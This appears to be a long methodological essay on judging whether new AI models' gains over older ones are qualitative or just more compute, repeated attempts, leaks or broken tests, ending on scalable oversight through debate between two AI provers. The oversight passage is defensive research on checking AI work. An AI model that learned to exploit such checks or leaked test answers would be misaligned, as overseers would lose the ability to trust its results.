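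Two proofs from late November show a similar mixture. Anthropic and OpenAI separately released proofs of Leslie Valiant's conjecture VP ≠ VNP on the same day. The conjecture states that small circuits of additions and multiplications can't compute the permanent, a particular formula on matrices. From a first look, Aaronson thought that both proofs used similar techniques, a difficult new kind of compression followed by diagonalisation, which he called "the oldest trick in the book". If the two laboratories' models reached similar ideas independently, those ideas were probably not a fluke of one model or one lucky run. The similarity doesn't show that older models could have reached them.

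### What the published proof leaves out

A finished proof doesn't show the failed attempts that preceded it. The same proof could come from a model that found it almost immediately or from one that tried thousands of approaches and kept the one that worked.

Published accounts differ greatly in how much they disclose. *Constant-Round Massively Parallel Algorithms for Approximate MSTs in Metric Spaces* (2026), which uses many processors to find spanning trees of nearly minimum total weight, attributes the ideas behind two of its theorems to discussions between its authors and ChatGPT-6 Astra. A reader can't tell who contributed what. OpenAI discloses far more about its work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow and were the subject of a million-dollar prize problem. The software developer Simon Willison quotes the figures from OpenAI's account on his weblog.

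| Result | What the account discloses about the search |
|---|---|
| 3SUM and shortest paths | One session, 16 million output tokens, no human input |
| Navier–Stokes equations | 88 hours, 2.7 million messages between agents, about 130 billion output tokens |
| Minimum spanning trees | Model, effort settings and "minimal human intellectual intervention" |
| Approximate spanning trees | Ideas developed in discussions with a named model |

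The Navier–Stokes search used about 8,000 times as many tokens as the 3SUM session. A token is roughly three-quarters of an English word, so a thousand mathematicians each writing 10,000 words a day would need about 27 years to write as much as the search did. In a search this large, the number of attempts could explain much of the success, even if each agent reasoned roughly as a person would.

The 3SUM figure covers only the session that succeeded, so it is weaker evidence of the opposite than it looks. The employee was investigating several open problems, and the paper doesn't report how many sessions failed. Willison estimated that the 300 billion output tokens OpenAI's agents used on all the problems they attempted in that effort would cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public price. At that price, a 16-million-token session costs $800. If a model finds the algorithm in one session out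 of a thousand, a 95% chance of success takes about 3,000 sessions, or $2.4 million. If it finds the algorithm in one session out of a million, the same chance costs $2.4 billion, even though the published algorithm would be identical.

Choosing which problems to report after seeing the results has the same effect as repeating attempts. A laboratory that tries 10,000 open problems with a 1% chance of solving each will solve about a hundred. Aaronson was surprised that his conjecture with Ambainis was missing from OpenAI's October release, because he assumed the company had tried it. Without a list of failures, outsiders have to guess which problems a laboratory tried and didn't solve.

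Laboratories sometimes report failures. Anthropic disclosed that Claude had failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which says that all nontrivial zeros of the Riemann zeta function lie on one line. But the attempt raised the proven share of zeros on the line from 41.6% to 67.2%. In November, Anthropic released a proof of the full hypothesis. A failure followed within months by a success is the kind of case an evaluator wants, but only if the two attempts had comparable budgets, tools and human help.

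### A record that could settle the question

To classify a discovery, an evaluator would need to know how many problems the laboratory tried, how many attempts it made at each, and how many tokens the failed attempts used. The evaluator would also need a record of everything the model received, such as prompts, papers, corrections and hints that a solution was near. OpenAI began its Navier–Stokes effort after hearing a rumour about other researchers' work on the problem. Even a rumour with no mathematical content can help, because it suggests that the problem is worth a large budget.

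Complete transcripts would show when the decisive idea first appeared and what prompted it. In the 3SUM case, the model might have tried known identities until one worked, or worked out which properties an identity needed and then looked for one that had them. An older model or a patient graduate student could repeat the first kind of search. The second depends more on judgment, but a person could still recognise it as good reasoning. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* provides part of this record, with a timeline and verbatim excerpts from Claude's reasoning, but for a theorem that people had already proved. Selected excerpts are also of limited use here because judging the size of the search requires seeing the discarded attempts.

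Even a complete record of one model's search doesn't show what an earlier model would have done, so the evaluator has to run the earlier model on the same problem, with the same papers and tools and without access to the published solution. For 3SUM, 3,000 sessions with the earlier model at $800 each would cost $2.4 million, less than half the cost of 130 billion tokens at Willison's price. If one of those sessions succeeded, the newer model's gain on that problem would be quantitative for anyone able to spend that much.

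If all of them failed, a hint would help locate the difficulty. The evaluator could tell the older model to try pruning Coppersmith's algorithm with Schönhage's identity. If the model then completed the proof, it had lacked only the idea of where to look. If it still failed, the abilities it lacked would include showing why the pruned tree is small enough.

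## What a single score, trend or time horizon can reveal

Few evaluators can afford to rerun an older model thousands of times on one problem. Most public evidence about AI progress is instead a single capability score per model, a trend line through those scores, or the length of the tasks a model can complete. These summaries rank models fairly well, but a higher rank can come from longer thinking, fewer slips or a new kind of reasoning.

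### One number per model

Many capability scores use item response theory, a statistical method from human testing. It gives each test-taker an ability, θ, and each question a difficulty, *b*. The chance of a right answer depends on the gap between them:

$$P(\text{correct})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-a(\theta-b)}}.$$

The number *a*, the question's *discrimination*, controls how sharply the question separates weaker test-takers from stronger ones. With *a* = 1, a model of ability 1 has a 73% chance of correctly answering a question of difficulty 0 and a 27% chance of correctly answering one of difficulty 2. With *a* = 2, those chances become 88% and 12%.

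A computer estimates abilities and difficulties by searching for the values that best fit the recorded answers, which makes it possible to compare models that took different tests. If one model scores 80% on questions of difficulty 0 and another scores 50% on questions of difficulty 3, their abilities are about 1.4 and 3 (with *a* = 1), so the second model is stronger despite its lower score.

The Epoch Capabilities Index applies the same formula to whole benchmarks instead of single questions. In an example from *General capability* (Lewis, 2026), a model that scores 88% on a benchmark is two units above the benchmark's difficulty and one that scores 27% is one unit below, so the two models are three units apart. The index combines about 50 benchmarks and 200 models this way. Epoch AI then chooses the zero and the size of a unit, much as the makers of IQ tests chose 100 for the average.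 GPT-5 now scores 150 but scored 2.7 on an earlier version of the scale, so it makes no sense to call a model with 150 points 15% more capable than one with 130.

The formula has no term for test-time compute, so a model that needs a million tokens to answer a question gets the same credit as one that needs a thousand.

### More thinking on the same scale

*GIM* (Patel, Rezende and McClain, 2026) measured how far thinking alone can move a model along such a scale. Its benchmark has 820 new problems that rely on widely available knowledge but require several kinds of reasoning at once. In one problem, the model has to identify the building that hosted a meeting described in a letter dated October 4, 1955. The letterhead has a ZIP code, and ZIP codes didn't exist until 1963, so the meeting probably never happened.

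The researchers ran 11 models at several thinking levels and treated each combination of model and level as a separate test-taker. The table shows the largest gains.

| Model | Gain in ability from low to high effort |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.92 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.88 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 0.74 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.65 |
| GPT-5 | 0.62 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.62 |

A gain of 0.92 raises a model's score from 50% to about 72% on a question with a discrimination of 1. The leaderboard spans only about 3 units, and Patel and colleagues consider gains of this size comparable to the spread between two frontier models. Someone who saw only a 0.9 rise in a leaderboard score could not tell whether the developer had trained a better model or raised the thinking level of the old one. Raising the thinking level eventually adds little, and GPT-5.4 Pro gained only 0.012 from the step above high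 effort.

Scoring each thinking level separately partly distinguishes qualitative gains from quantitative ones. Suppose an older model scores 0.4 at low effort and 1.2 at high effort. If a newer model scores 1.2 at low effort, the older one can match its overall score by thinking for longer, and the gain is quantitative. If the newer model scores 1.8, the older one can't match it at either setting, though it still might with repeated attempts or a larger budget.

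### Profiles instead of totals

Two models with the same ability score may be good at different things, and longer thinking helps more with some problems than others. In the GIM experiments, raising effort from low to medium added an average of 0.42 units on spatial and intuitive problems and 0.37 on quantitative ones, but only 0.17 on problems that mainly test whether a model follows constraints. Going from medium to high added the most on logical problems (0.26) and about half as much on spatial problems and world knowledge. An upgrade that mostly improved world knowledge would therefore show a different pattern of gains from an increase in thinking time.

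In practice, GIM is of limited use for this. A model's ability in any one category is usually within a few tenths of a unit of its overall ability, probably because each problem draws on several skills at once.

*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) describes ADeLe, a method that separates the skills each question requires. It has rubrics for a fixed list of demands, such as verbal comprehension, attention, metacognition and several kinds of knowledge. A language model uses the rubrics to rate how much of each a question requires. An evaluator can then estimate the tested model's ability on each dimension from how its success changes as that demand rises, which produces a profile of abilities instead of a single score.

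Earlier researchers looked for underlying abilities by analysing which benchmark scores rise and fall together. One group found three abilities and another found one. Such results depend on which models the researchers include, whereas ADeLe can profile a single model by itself. Zhou's team also point out in the *ADELE technical blog* that crediting language models with only one to three underlying abilities is inconsistent with calling their abilities jagged.

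One of ADeLe's dimensions, *volume*, covers effects such as the length of a question. Rating it separately helps distinguish long questions from ones that are hard to reason about. Zhou and colleagues argue that some published reasoning tests confused the two.

To analyze a capability gain this way, an evaluator would need profiles of the older model at low effort, the older model at high effort and the newer model. Suppose extra thinking raises the older model from level 3 to level 4 on logical reasoning but leaves it at level 2 on metacognition, while the newer model reaches level 4 on both. Longer thinking could then account for the logical gain but not the metacognitive one. The evaluator would still have to try other uses of compute before calling the metacognitive gain qualitative. The dimensions are also fixed in advance, so an ability missing from them would show up only indirectly,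 for example as success on questions that, based on its profile, the model was expected to fail.

### Time horizons and half-lives

A model's *time horizon* expresses its ability as a length of time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% horizon as the task length at which the model is predicted to succeed half the time. Task length is the time a human expert takes, not the time the model spends working. METR fits a curve of success against task length. Lewis notes that this curve is essentially the item response formula again, with the logarithm of human time as the difficulty and the logarithm of the horizon as the ability.

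A longer horizon sounds like an ability to do a new class of task, but it may reflect only fewer mistakes. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of human work, as a radioactive atom has the same chance of decaying in each minute. An agent with a 50% horizon of *h* then completes a task of length *t* with probability

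$$S(t)=2^{-t/h}.$$

An agent with a half-life of one hour has a 50% chance of getting through each hour of a task without failing, so it completes a four-hour task 6% of the time. Halving its failure rate doubles the half-life to two hours and raises its success on the four-hour task to 25%, even though it hasn't learned to do anything new. If a computer can check the result, giving the original agent five attempts works about as well as giving the improved agent one.

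METR found that horizons doubled every seven months. In Ord's model, a failure rate that halved every seven months would produce the same trend. The model also implies that doubling a task's length squares the chance of success, and that the 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR estimated an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, a ratio of about a quarter. Ord considered this close enough to the model's prediction given the noise.

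### Long tasks made of easy steps

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, studied how far reliability alone can carry a model. Because success rates multiply from step to step, a model that gets each step right with probability *p* and never corrects a mistake has a 50% chance of completing about

$$H=\frac{\ln 0.5}{\ln p}$$

steps. A model that is 99% accurate can manage 69 steps and one that is 99.9% accurate can manage 693. A benchmark of single steps would show an improvement of less than one percentage point, while the time horizon would grow tenfold.

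The experiments used a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. The model receives a list of common five-letter words, each paired with a whole number. It then gets one word per turn and has to keep a running total of the numbers. Nearly all the models got the first step right, but without a chain of thought even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% accuracy on the whole task within 15 turns.

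The models' accuracy per step also fell as the task went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced a model's earlier answers with ones that contained a chosen share of errors. The more errors this history contained, the more the model made at turn 100. Larger models had the same weakness, but Qwen3 models with thinking switched on did not.

When models received many words in a single turn, thinking greatly increased how many numbers they could add. Without it, DeepSeek-V3 could add no more than six with 80% accuracy, while its thinking counterpart R1 could add over 100. Among the leading models of 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 120, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 432 and GPT-5 reached 2,176.

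GPT-5's lead comes entirely from looking up and adding numbers, which all these models can do. The lead also looks quantitative, because an evaluator could split the 2,176 words into 17 lists of 128, have Claude add up each list several times, and sum the most common subtotal from each list. Real projects are harder to split, and the researchers say good execution is necessary but not sufficient for those projects.

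### Whether the failure rate is constant

Later evidence persuaded Ord that his original model was wrong. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord accepted a new analysis of METR's data that added a second number, *k*, to the formula:

$$S(t)=2^{-(t/h)^k}.$$

A value of 1 gives the half-life model. Below 1, the failure rate falls as the task goes on, and above 1 it rises. The estimates were about 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people. The table shows what this means for a 50% horizon of one hour.

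| Task length | *k* = 1 | *k* = 0.6 (AI agents) | *k* = 0.37 (people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 minutes | 93% | 84% | 74% |
| 1 hour | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 4 hours | 6% | 20% | 31% |
| 16 hours | 0.002% | 3% | 14% |

Whether a gain looks qualitative can depend on the choice of curve. If a newer model reliably completes 16-hour tasks, an older one with a one-hour horizon would need about 196,000 attempts for a 95% chance of completing such a task when *k* is 1, but only about 115 when *k* is 0.6. Ord also found that *k* had hardly changed as models improved. Newer models had a lower failure rate throughout the task, as one would expect if they were mostly becoming more reliable.

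However, the figure of 115 is based on the assumption that every 16-hour task is equally hard for the model. Suppose instead that an agent has a 90% chance of getting through each hour of an easy task and a 10% chance of getting through each hour of a hard one. With equal numbers of each, it completes 50% of one-hour tasks and 41% of two-hour tasks, not the 25% that a single half-life would predict. The failure rate is constant within every task, but it seems to fall over time because the agent fails most of the hard tasks early. Extra attempts would help greatly with the easy tasks and hardly at all with the hard ones.

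METR's data look much more like a mixture of tasks that a model reliably passes and tasks that it reliably fails than like a 50% chance on every task. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third and had mixed results on the rest. METR usually runs each task six times, and a model with a 50% chance of success would fail all six runs less than 2% of the time. But six failures are still compatible with a success rate of up to 39% on that task.

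Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved that curves like METR's can't settle whether failure rates fall, because any curve shallow enough to suggest a falling rate could also come from tasks with constant or even rising rates. Repeated runs can distinguish these cases. In the example above, the agent completes the same one-hour task twice in a row 41% of the time, exactly its success rate on two-hour tasks. If it succeeded twice in a row more often than that, the failure rate would be rising within tasks, and if it did so less often, the rate would be falling.

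When Zhao applied this idea to METR's runs, no model showed clear evidence of a falling rate. For all five leading models in METR's original data, the results pointed to a rising rate. The newer data were less consistent. When Zhao used only tasks that people had completed under timed conditions, none of the ten leading models showed a clear trend in either direction.

Even this test assumes that the first hour of a long task is as hard as a one-hour task. Zhao checked a similar assumption by giving Qwen3-8B 100 chains of simple arithmetic and running each chain eight times at each of two lengths. The model got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the chain ended there, but in only 573 of 800 when it continued to step 48. A second model showed a larger drop at greater lengths. In follow-up experiments, the longer lists of numbers in the prompt accounted for the largest part of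 the drop.

When Zhao presented steps 25 to 48 as a new task, with the correct starting value, the model's error rate returned to that of a short task. This is another reason to test an older model on the parts of a long task separately. Zhao recommends recording whether each run is still correct at fixed checkpoints, since a score for the whole task can't show where a run went wrong.

### Jumps above the trend

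A sudden departure from a steady trend can suggest a new kind of reasoning but doesn't establish it. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found an acceleration on three of four measures: the Epoch Capabilities Index, METR's time horizons and a mathematics index. Reasoning models started from a higher level and improved two to three times as fast as other models. The paper did not find an acceleration on WeirdML, which gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, but WeirdML had little data from before reasoning models.

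The clearest acceleration on record began when developers started using more reinforcement learning and much more test-time compute, letting models think for longer before answering. Epoch AI notes that these changes happened within a few months of one another, so the trend can't show how much each contributed.

Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, is a more recent case. On Anthropic's version of the capabilities index, the company's best models had been gaining about 13.6 points a year. Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above that trend, or about five months ahead of it. Claude Opus 4.7, announced nine days later, was only 1 point above it. If Anthropic had found a new way of reasoning that transferred easily to other models, Opus 4.7 might have shown more of the jump, but the two releases were so close together that this is weak evidence against such a discovery.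 METR's time horizons can't show how large the jump was. When METR added Mythos Preview in May, it warned that its tasks don't support reliable measurements above 16 hours.

Lewis raises a more basic objection, that no existing measure of AI capability has equal intervals. A rise from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius is the same increase in temperature as a rise from 20 to 30, but nobody has shown that ten points on an AI index always represent the same improvement. METR's 50% horizon was 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 for Opus 4.6. In minutes, the increase was larger than all previous progress in AI combined, but it was also 1.3 doublings, each of which corresponds to only about 6 percentage points on METR's set of tasks.

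Lewis suspects that exponential growth in time horizons reflects people as much as AI, because the time a person needs rises exponentially with a task's difficulty. That time also depends on who does the task. METR's own engineers completed some tasks from their everyday work about ten times as fast as the people METR had hired to measure how long the tasks take.

The capabilities index's intervals come from the S-shaped curve in its formula, and other curves can fit the data equally well. The index also assumes that the curve has the same basic shape for every benchmark. Lewis found that benchmarks released since 2024 have about 1.5 times the discrimination of earlier ones. For example, an improvement of one unit raises a score from 50% to 73% if the discrimination is 1, but to 82% if it is 1.5. Lewis suggests that this difference could have produced some of the acceleration that Epoch AI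 reported, but calls the evidence far from conclusive. The formula is meant to correct for differences in discrimination, but the correction is only as good as the assumption about the curve's shape.

A model's time horizon can also fall when it succeeds at more tasks. According to Lewis, changing all of Opus 4.6's failures on short tasks to successes would lower its horizon by about 25%, because the fitted curve would become steeper and cross 50% at a shorter task length.

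Some jumps can still be meaningful despite this objection. Lewis accepts that people can often rank differences roughly without a proper scale. For instance, the gap in democracy between the United States and North Korea is clearly larger than that between Iceland and the United States. A very large jump on several unrelated measures would be hard to explain as a quirk of one scale.

### What a jump can be evidence of

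A jump in a score alone is weak evidence of a change in kind, because a larger model, longer thinking, fewer slips on long tasks or a change in the benchmarks can also produce one. The jump supports a change in kind only to the extent that such a change would make it more likely than these ordinary explanations would. A smooth trend is only weak evidence against a change in kind, since many small insights could produce such a trend, as in the Hex experiments.

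Results on individual tasks are more informative. Suppose two evaluations, each with 100 tasks, both show a rise from 60% to 80%. In the first, the older model solves every task 60% of the time and the newer model solves every task 80% of the time. If a computer can check the answers, the older model reaches 84% with two attempts per task, so the gain is quantitative. In the second, the older model always solves the same 60 tasks and never solves the other 40, while the newer model always solves those 60 and 20 more. An evaluator should test the older model much more thoroughly on those 20 tasks to see whether the gain is a change in kind.

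## Reaching a verdict when the tests disagree

Most real comparisons fall between those two cases. Extra tokens close part of the gap and repeated attempts close some more, but a few problems remain unsolved. The invented comparison below shows how an evaluator can combine the results.

### A worked example

Models A and B each try 100 problems once, with a limit of 10,000 tokens per problem, and a program checks the answers. A, the older model, solves 20. B solves 60, including all of A's 20. The evaluator then tests A again on the 40 problems that only B solved.

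With 160,000 tokens per problem, 16 times the original limit, A solves 25 of the 40, which brings its total to 45. The evaluator then gives A 1,000 attempts at each of the remaining 15, with the same token limit, and A solves 10 of them at least once. Experts study B's solutions to the five problems A never solved. Three combine known steps, and two use methods the experts don't recognize.

If A's tokens cost $1 per million, the 40-point gain divides as follows.

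| What A needed | Points of the gain | Cost per problem |
|---|---|---|
| Longer thinking | 25 | $0.16 |
| Repeated attempts | 10 | up to $160 |
| Unexplained | 5 | unsolved after $160 |

At least 35 of the 40 points are therefore a quantitative gain for anyone willing to spend $160 on a problem. The split of those 35 points into 25 and 10 is less certain, because it depends on the order of the tests. Sixteen short attempts use as many tokens as one long attempt, and A might have gained some of the 25 points that way. The split doesn't affect the verdict, since both kinds of extra compute count as quantitative.

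Chance affects B's results too. In *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026), a small coding agent failed 83 tasks in all eight of its runs. Modified versions of the agent then solved seven of those tasks, in 10 of 664 runs. The paper attributes these successes to chance and doesn't count them as new abilities. B may also have solved some of the last five problems by luck. If its true success rate on one of them is 1 in 500, an equally good model would have about a 14% chance of failing 1,000 times in a row. The evaluator should rerun B on these problems before looking for an explanation of A's failures.

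The table also explains only the gap at 10,000 tokens. With 160,000 tokens, B might solve 75 problems, and the 15 new ones would need the same analysis.

### What 1,000 failures establish

For one problem chosen in advance, 1,000 straight failures put A's success rate below about 0.3% with 95% confidence. But the evaluator tested 15 problems, which gave A more chances to fail every try on a problem it can sometimes solve. *Practical Boundary Degeneracy and Reverse-Martingale Limits in Sequential Binary Models* (2026) gives an event with a probability of 0.5% about a 0.67% chance of never happening in 1,000 tries. If A had that success rate on all 15 problems, there would be a 10% chance that it failed all 1,000 tries on at least one of them.

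*Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) gives a simple, cautious correction. With *M* problems, *n* attempts at each and an error probability of α, the highest plausible success rate on any problem that the model never solved is about

$$\frac{\ln(M/\alpha)}{n}.$$

For 15 problems, 1,000 attempts and α = 0.05, this is 0.57%. The evaluator has to set *M* to 15 instead of 5, because only A's failures singled out the five. The failures therefore show only that A rarely or never solves these problems when it starts afresh on each attempt.

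A's failures also show less if A could have kept its partial progress. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) considers an agent that has to pass four milestones in order and has failed ten tests at each. If every failure sends the agent back to the start, this record supports the claim that it has at most a 1% chance of finishing within 169 attempts at individual milestones. If the agent keeps each milestone it passes, the record supports that claim for only 10 attempts. An evaluator who can check A's work partway through should therefore let A build on correct steps before giving up on the last five problems.

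### Finding where the older model gets stuck

The experts' labels describe how familiar B's solutions look, not whether A could have found them. Besides testing A on each step separately, the evaluator can use a method that Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, proposes: give A the first *t* steps of a known solution and measure how often it completes the rest. If *H*(*t*) is that success rate, the benefit of the supplied steps is

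$$G(t)=H(t)-H(0).$$

Suppose that on one of the five problems, A never succeeds alone, succeeds 2% of the time after receiving the first step, and succeeds 70% of the time after receiving the second. A can evidently carry out most of the solution itself, but it probably couldn't find the second step.

Qu's own experiments show why such tests can mislead. Qu trained small models to perform two operations on five-digit strings. One moves the first digit to the end (12345 becomes 23451), and the other adds three to the first digit (12345 becomes 42345). Three models learned both operations almost perfectly, but none solved any of 150 problems that combined them, even with 64 attempts per problem. After reinforcement learning, two still solved none, but the third solved 48% on the first attempt. This model had occasionally solved combined problems before reinforcement learning, on 6 of 2,000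 practice prompts, so its failures on the test problems had hidden a rare ability.

Other models in the study nearly always failed the second operation when it was the whole task, but performed it correctly within some longer solutions. Failing a test of a single step is therefore weak evidence that a model can't perform that step.

An evaluator who can see the probability A assigns to each token can also measure how badly A predicts B's solutions (their perplexity). This takes little compute but can miss a single unlikely step. In *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, the trained model's solutions had high perplexity under the base model.

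### The same problems given to human experts

Now suppose the evaluator gives B's 60 problems to teams of specialists. The teams have up to three months per problem and the same tools and reference works as B, but can't see B's solutions. These results are also invented.

| | Experts solve | Experts fail |
|---|---|---|
| A matches B with extra compute | 53 | 2 |
| A never matches B | 4 | 1 |

The two comparisons give different verdicts on six problems. B solved four that A could not solve in 1,000 attempts but that experts can solve with enough time, so the gain over experts is quantitative. A needed only more compute to solve the other two, but the experts failed on them. An evaluator who compared only the two models would miss that both can solve problems the experts can't.

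The experts' failures are much weaker evidence than A's, because nobody can test a thousand independent teams. If three teams fail, the success rate of such teams could still be as high as 63%. The comparison also depends on the time limit. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) notes that on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, the best agents once scored about four times as high as human experts when both had two hours, but the humans scored twice as high with 32 hours.

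Published human baselines seldom include enough detail for this comparison. *HumanVQA* (2026) checked reports on 101 benchmarks for models that handle images and text. Only 49 gave a human baseline, and only one of those stated a time limit. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations, asks for the number of participants, their qualifications and how the evaluators recruited them. Evaluators should also say whether participants could use AI. Jaffe and Sherburn did not let their experts use AI to design experiments or interpret results, because the human baseline would then have partly measured AI performance.

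### Patterns and rival explanations

| Result | Conclusion it supports | Rival explanation to rule out |
|---|---|---|
| A catches up with more tokens | Quantitative gain from longer thinking | Luck: A might have succeeded on a second short attempt |
| A catches up after many attempts | Quantitative gain from repeated attempts | Lucky guesses |
| A levels off well below B | Longer thinking alone won't close the gap | Poor prompting of A |
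| A always fails and B nearly always succeeds | Possible qualitative gain over A | Leaked test problems |
| B leads only on tasks that need searches or calculations | B is better at those tasks | A tool only B had |
| Experts fail after months of work | Possible qualitative gain over experts | Missing knowledge |

Leaked problems are especially troublesome because they produce the pattern that looks most like a qualitative gain. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 solved 31 programming tasks that the company had judged almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the task description did not clearly specify. GPT-5.2's chain of thought showed that it remembered the parameter from the software's release notes.

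To look for more leaks, OpenAI gave GPT-5 each task with its solution and let it question three other models for up to 15 turns. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some tasks. A second model checked the strongest cases to make sure GPT-5 hadn't revealed too much. An evaluator could also rewrite the last five problems with different details and test B on those.

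Broken tests can make the older model look worse than it is. OpenAI had engineers review 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs, and they found serious flaws in 59.4%. Some tests rejected correct programs because a function had the wrong name. An evaluator who focuses on problems that an older model keeps failing will therefore include a larger share of broken ones. If B passes a test that no correct solution should be expected to pass, a leak is a more likely explanation than better reasoning.

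OpenAI at first recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken too, and withdraws the recommendation. McFadyen and colleagues used 100 tasks from that benchmark, so faulty tests may account for some of the failures that extra tokens didn't fix.

Poor prompting can produce a gap almost as large as the one between A and B. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) cites forecasters who put Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score on SWE-bench Verified at 33% with a basic set-up and 62.2% with a better one. The evaluator also has to check that A used its larger budget. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) describes an agent that rejected six approaches in its first 14 hours, then never changed course in the remaining 110.

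If the models had different tools, the evaluator should run both models with the same tools, then both without them. Both models should also have the same limit on how many times they can use a tool. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* therefore measures success against both the number of attempts and the number of rounds of tool use.

To test for missing knowledge, the evaluator can supply a definition, a formula or an intermediate result and see whether the failure disappears. *STaD* (2026) found that such help raised scores more on hard mathematics than on school word problems. It counted a task as solved if any version of the hint worked, so a fair comparison would also give the model several attempts without a hint. The hints must not give away the answer, and *STaD* checked for this by changing the values in them. The evaluator can detect lucky guesses more easily,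 by reading A's successful attempts.

### Which tests to run first

When money is short, the evaluator should start with cheap tests that could make the expensive ones unnecessary. For the example above, a sensible order would be:

1. Check the 40 problems for broken tests and leaks, and remove any that fail.
2. Rerun B ten times on each remaining problem, which takes at most 4 million tokens.
3. Improve A's prompt, and give both models the same tools and reference material.
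4. Run A with 16 times the tokens, using up to 6.4 million in total.
5. Make 50 attempts at each of the 15 unsolved problems, using up to 120 million tokens, then test A on single steps and partial solutions.
6. Continue towards 1,000 attempts where A still seems to have a chance.
7. Ask experts to study B's solutions to whatever is left, and have other experts try those problems without seeing them.

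The full set of 1,000 attempts would take up to 2.4 billion tokens, or $2,400. Attempts on a problem can stop once A has found a valid solution. If A solved the ten problems after an average of 200 attempts each, this would reduce the cost to $1,120.

Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, also recommend concentrating on the hardest problems. For one simple way of estimating success within *k* attempts, they show that the best number of trial attempts at a problem with success rate *p* is proportional to

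$$\sqrt{p(1-p)^{2k-1}}.$$

When *k* is 1,000, a problem with a success rate of 0.05% should get about 3,000 times as many trial attempts as one with a success rate of 1%. The evaluator doesn't know these rates in advance, so their program repeatedly picks the problem that looks hardest and has had the fewest attempts.

Kazdan and colleagues estimate how success rates vary across a set of problems and use this to predict results for many more attempts. Using 10,000 attempts in total, they predicted the measured results of 10,000 attempts per problem much more accurately than earlier methods did. Such a forecast can help an evaluator decide whether to run more attempts. It can't show that a model is unable to solve a problem, because the method assumes that every success rate is above zero.

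### Reporting an undecided case

The evaluator should set the feasible budget before seeing the results, so that they can't choose one that gives the verdict they prefer. Qu recommends fixing such thresholds in advance and then checking how much the classification changes under other thresholds. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues allow an evaluator to return "unresolved" when the evidence doesn't support a claim, which is the right label for the last five problems. Showing that A has less than a 5% chance of solving each within 1,000 attempts would take about 58,000 failures per problem and cost about $46,000 in total.

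A report on the example could read:

> Of B's 40-point gain, 35 points are quantitative at a budget of $160 per problem. The other five points come from five problems and are unresolved. A failed each of these problems 1,000 times, with 160,000 tokens per attempt, so its success rate on each is probably below 0.57%. Three of B's solutions combine known steps, and experts could not classify the other two. Experts working independently solved four of the five problems.

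The report should include A's prompts and tools, B's success rate on the five problems, and the results of the checks for leaks and broken tests. It should also warn against applying the five-point figure too widely. If the 100 problems are a random sample from a larger collection, the unresolved share of that collection could be from about 2% to 11%. If someone later finds a prompt that lets A solve two of the five, the quantitative part of the gain rises to 37 points and three problems remain unresolved.

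## Why sped-up human reasoning can be checked in principle

If experts could have done an AI's work themselves with more time, they should also be able to check it, because a person can judge each step and, by judging them all, judge the whole. Checking a million steps at one minute each would be slow and expensive, taking about eight years of full-time work, but a person could understand all of it.

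AI systems already write far more than that. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026) estimates that a full-time reader would need roughly 3,500 to 4,500 years to read everything OpenAI's agents wrote while working on the Navier–Stokes equations. Nobody had to read it, because a computer could verify the final proof. Many tasks can't be checked this way. A contract, for example, is correct only if people will interpret it as its drafters intended, and a misplaced comma can cost millions of dollars. *Scalable oversight* refers to methods that let people judge AI work that is too long, plentiful or difficult to check unaided.

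### A debate over a million steps

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) proves that, under certain conditions, a person has to judge only a fixed number of steps, however long the work is. Two AI models, called *provers*, debate an answer, with prover A defending it and prover B disputing it. A *verifier* follows simple rules to decide which prover wins. When a step depends on human judgment, the verifier consults an *oracle*, which represents a person. In complexity theory, an oracle is a source of answers whose inner workings nobody can inspect.

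Suppose an AI has ruled on a million expense claims and added up the ones that company policy allows. Whether a particular dinner was a business expense is a matter of judgment, so an ordinary program can't check the result. A gives the total of the allowed claims as $84,310,250, and B disputes it.

The verifier asks A for the running total after 500,000 claims, and A answers $41,870,600. If the final total of $84,310,250 is wrong, then either the halfway total is wrong or the second half of the claims doesn't bring it up to the final total. B has done the whole calculation too, so it can pick a half that doesn't add up. A then gives the running total at the middle of that half, and B picks again. The disputed stretch shrinks from a million claims to 500,000, then 250,000, and after 20 rounds only one claim is left, because 2²⁰ is slightly more than a million.

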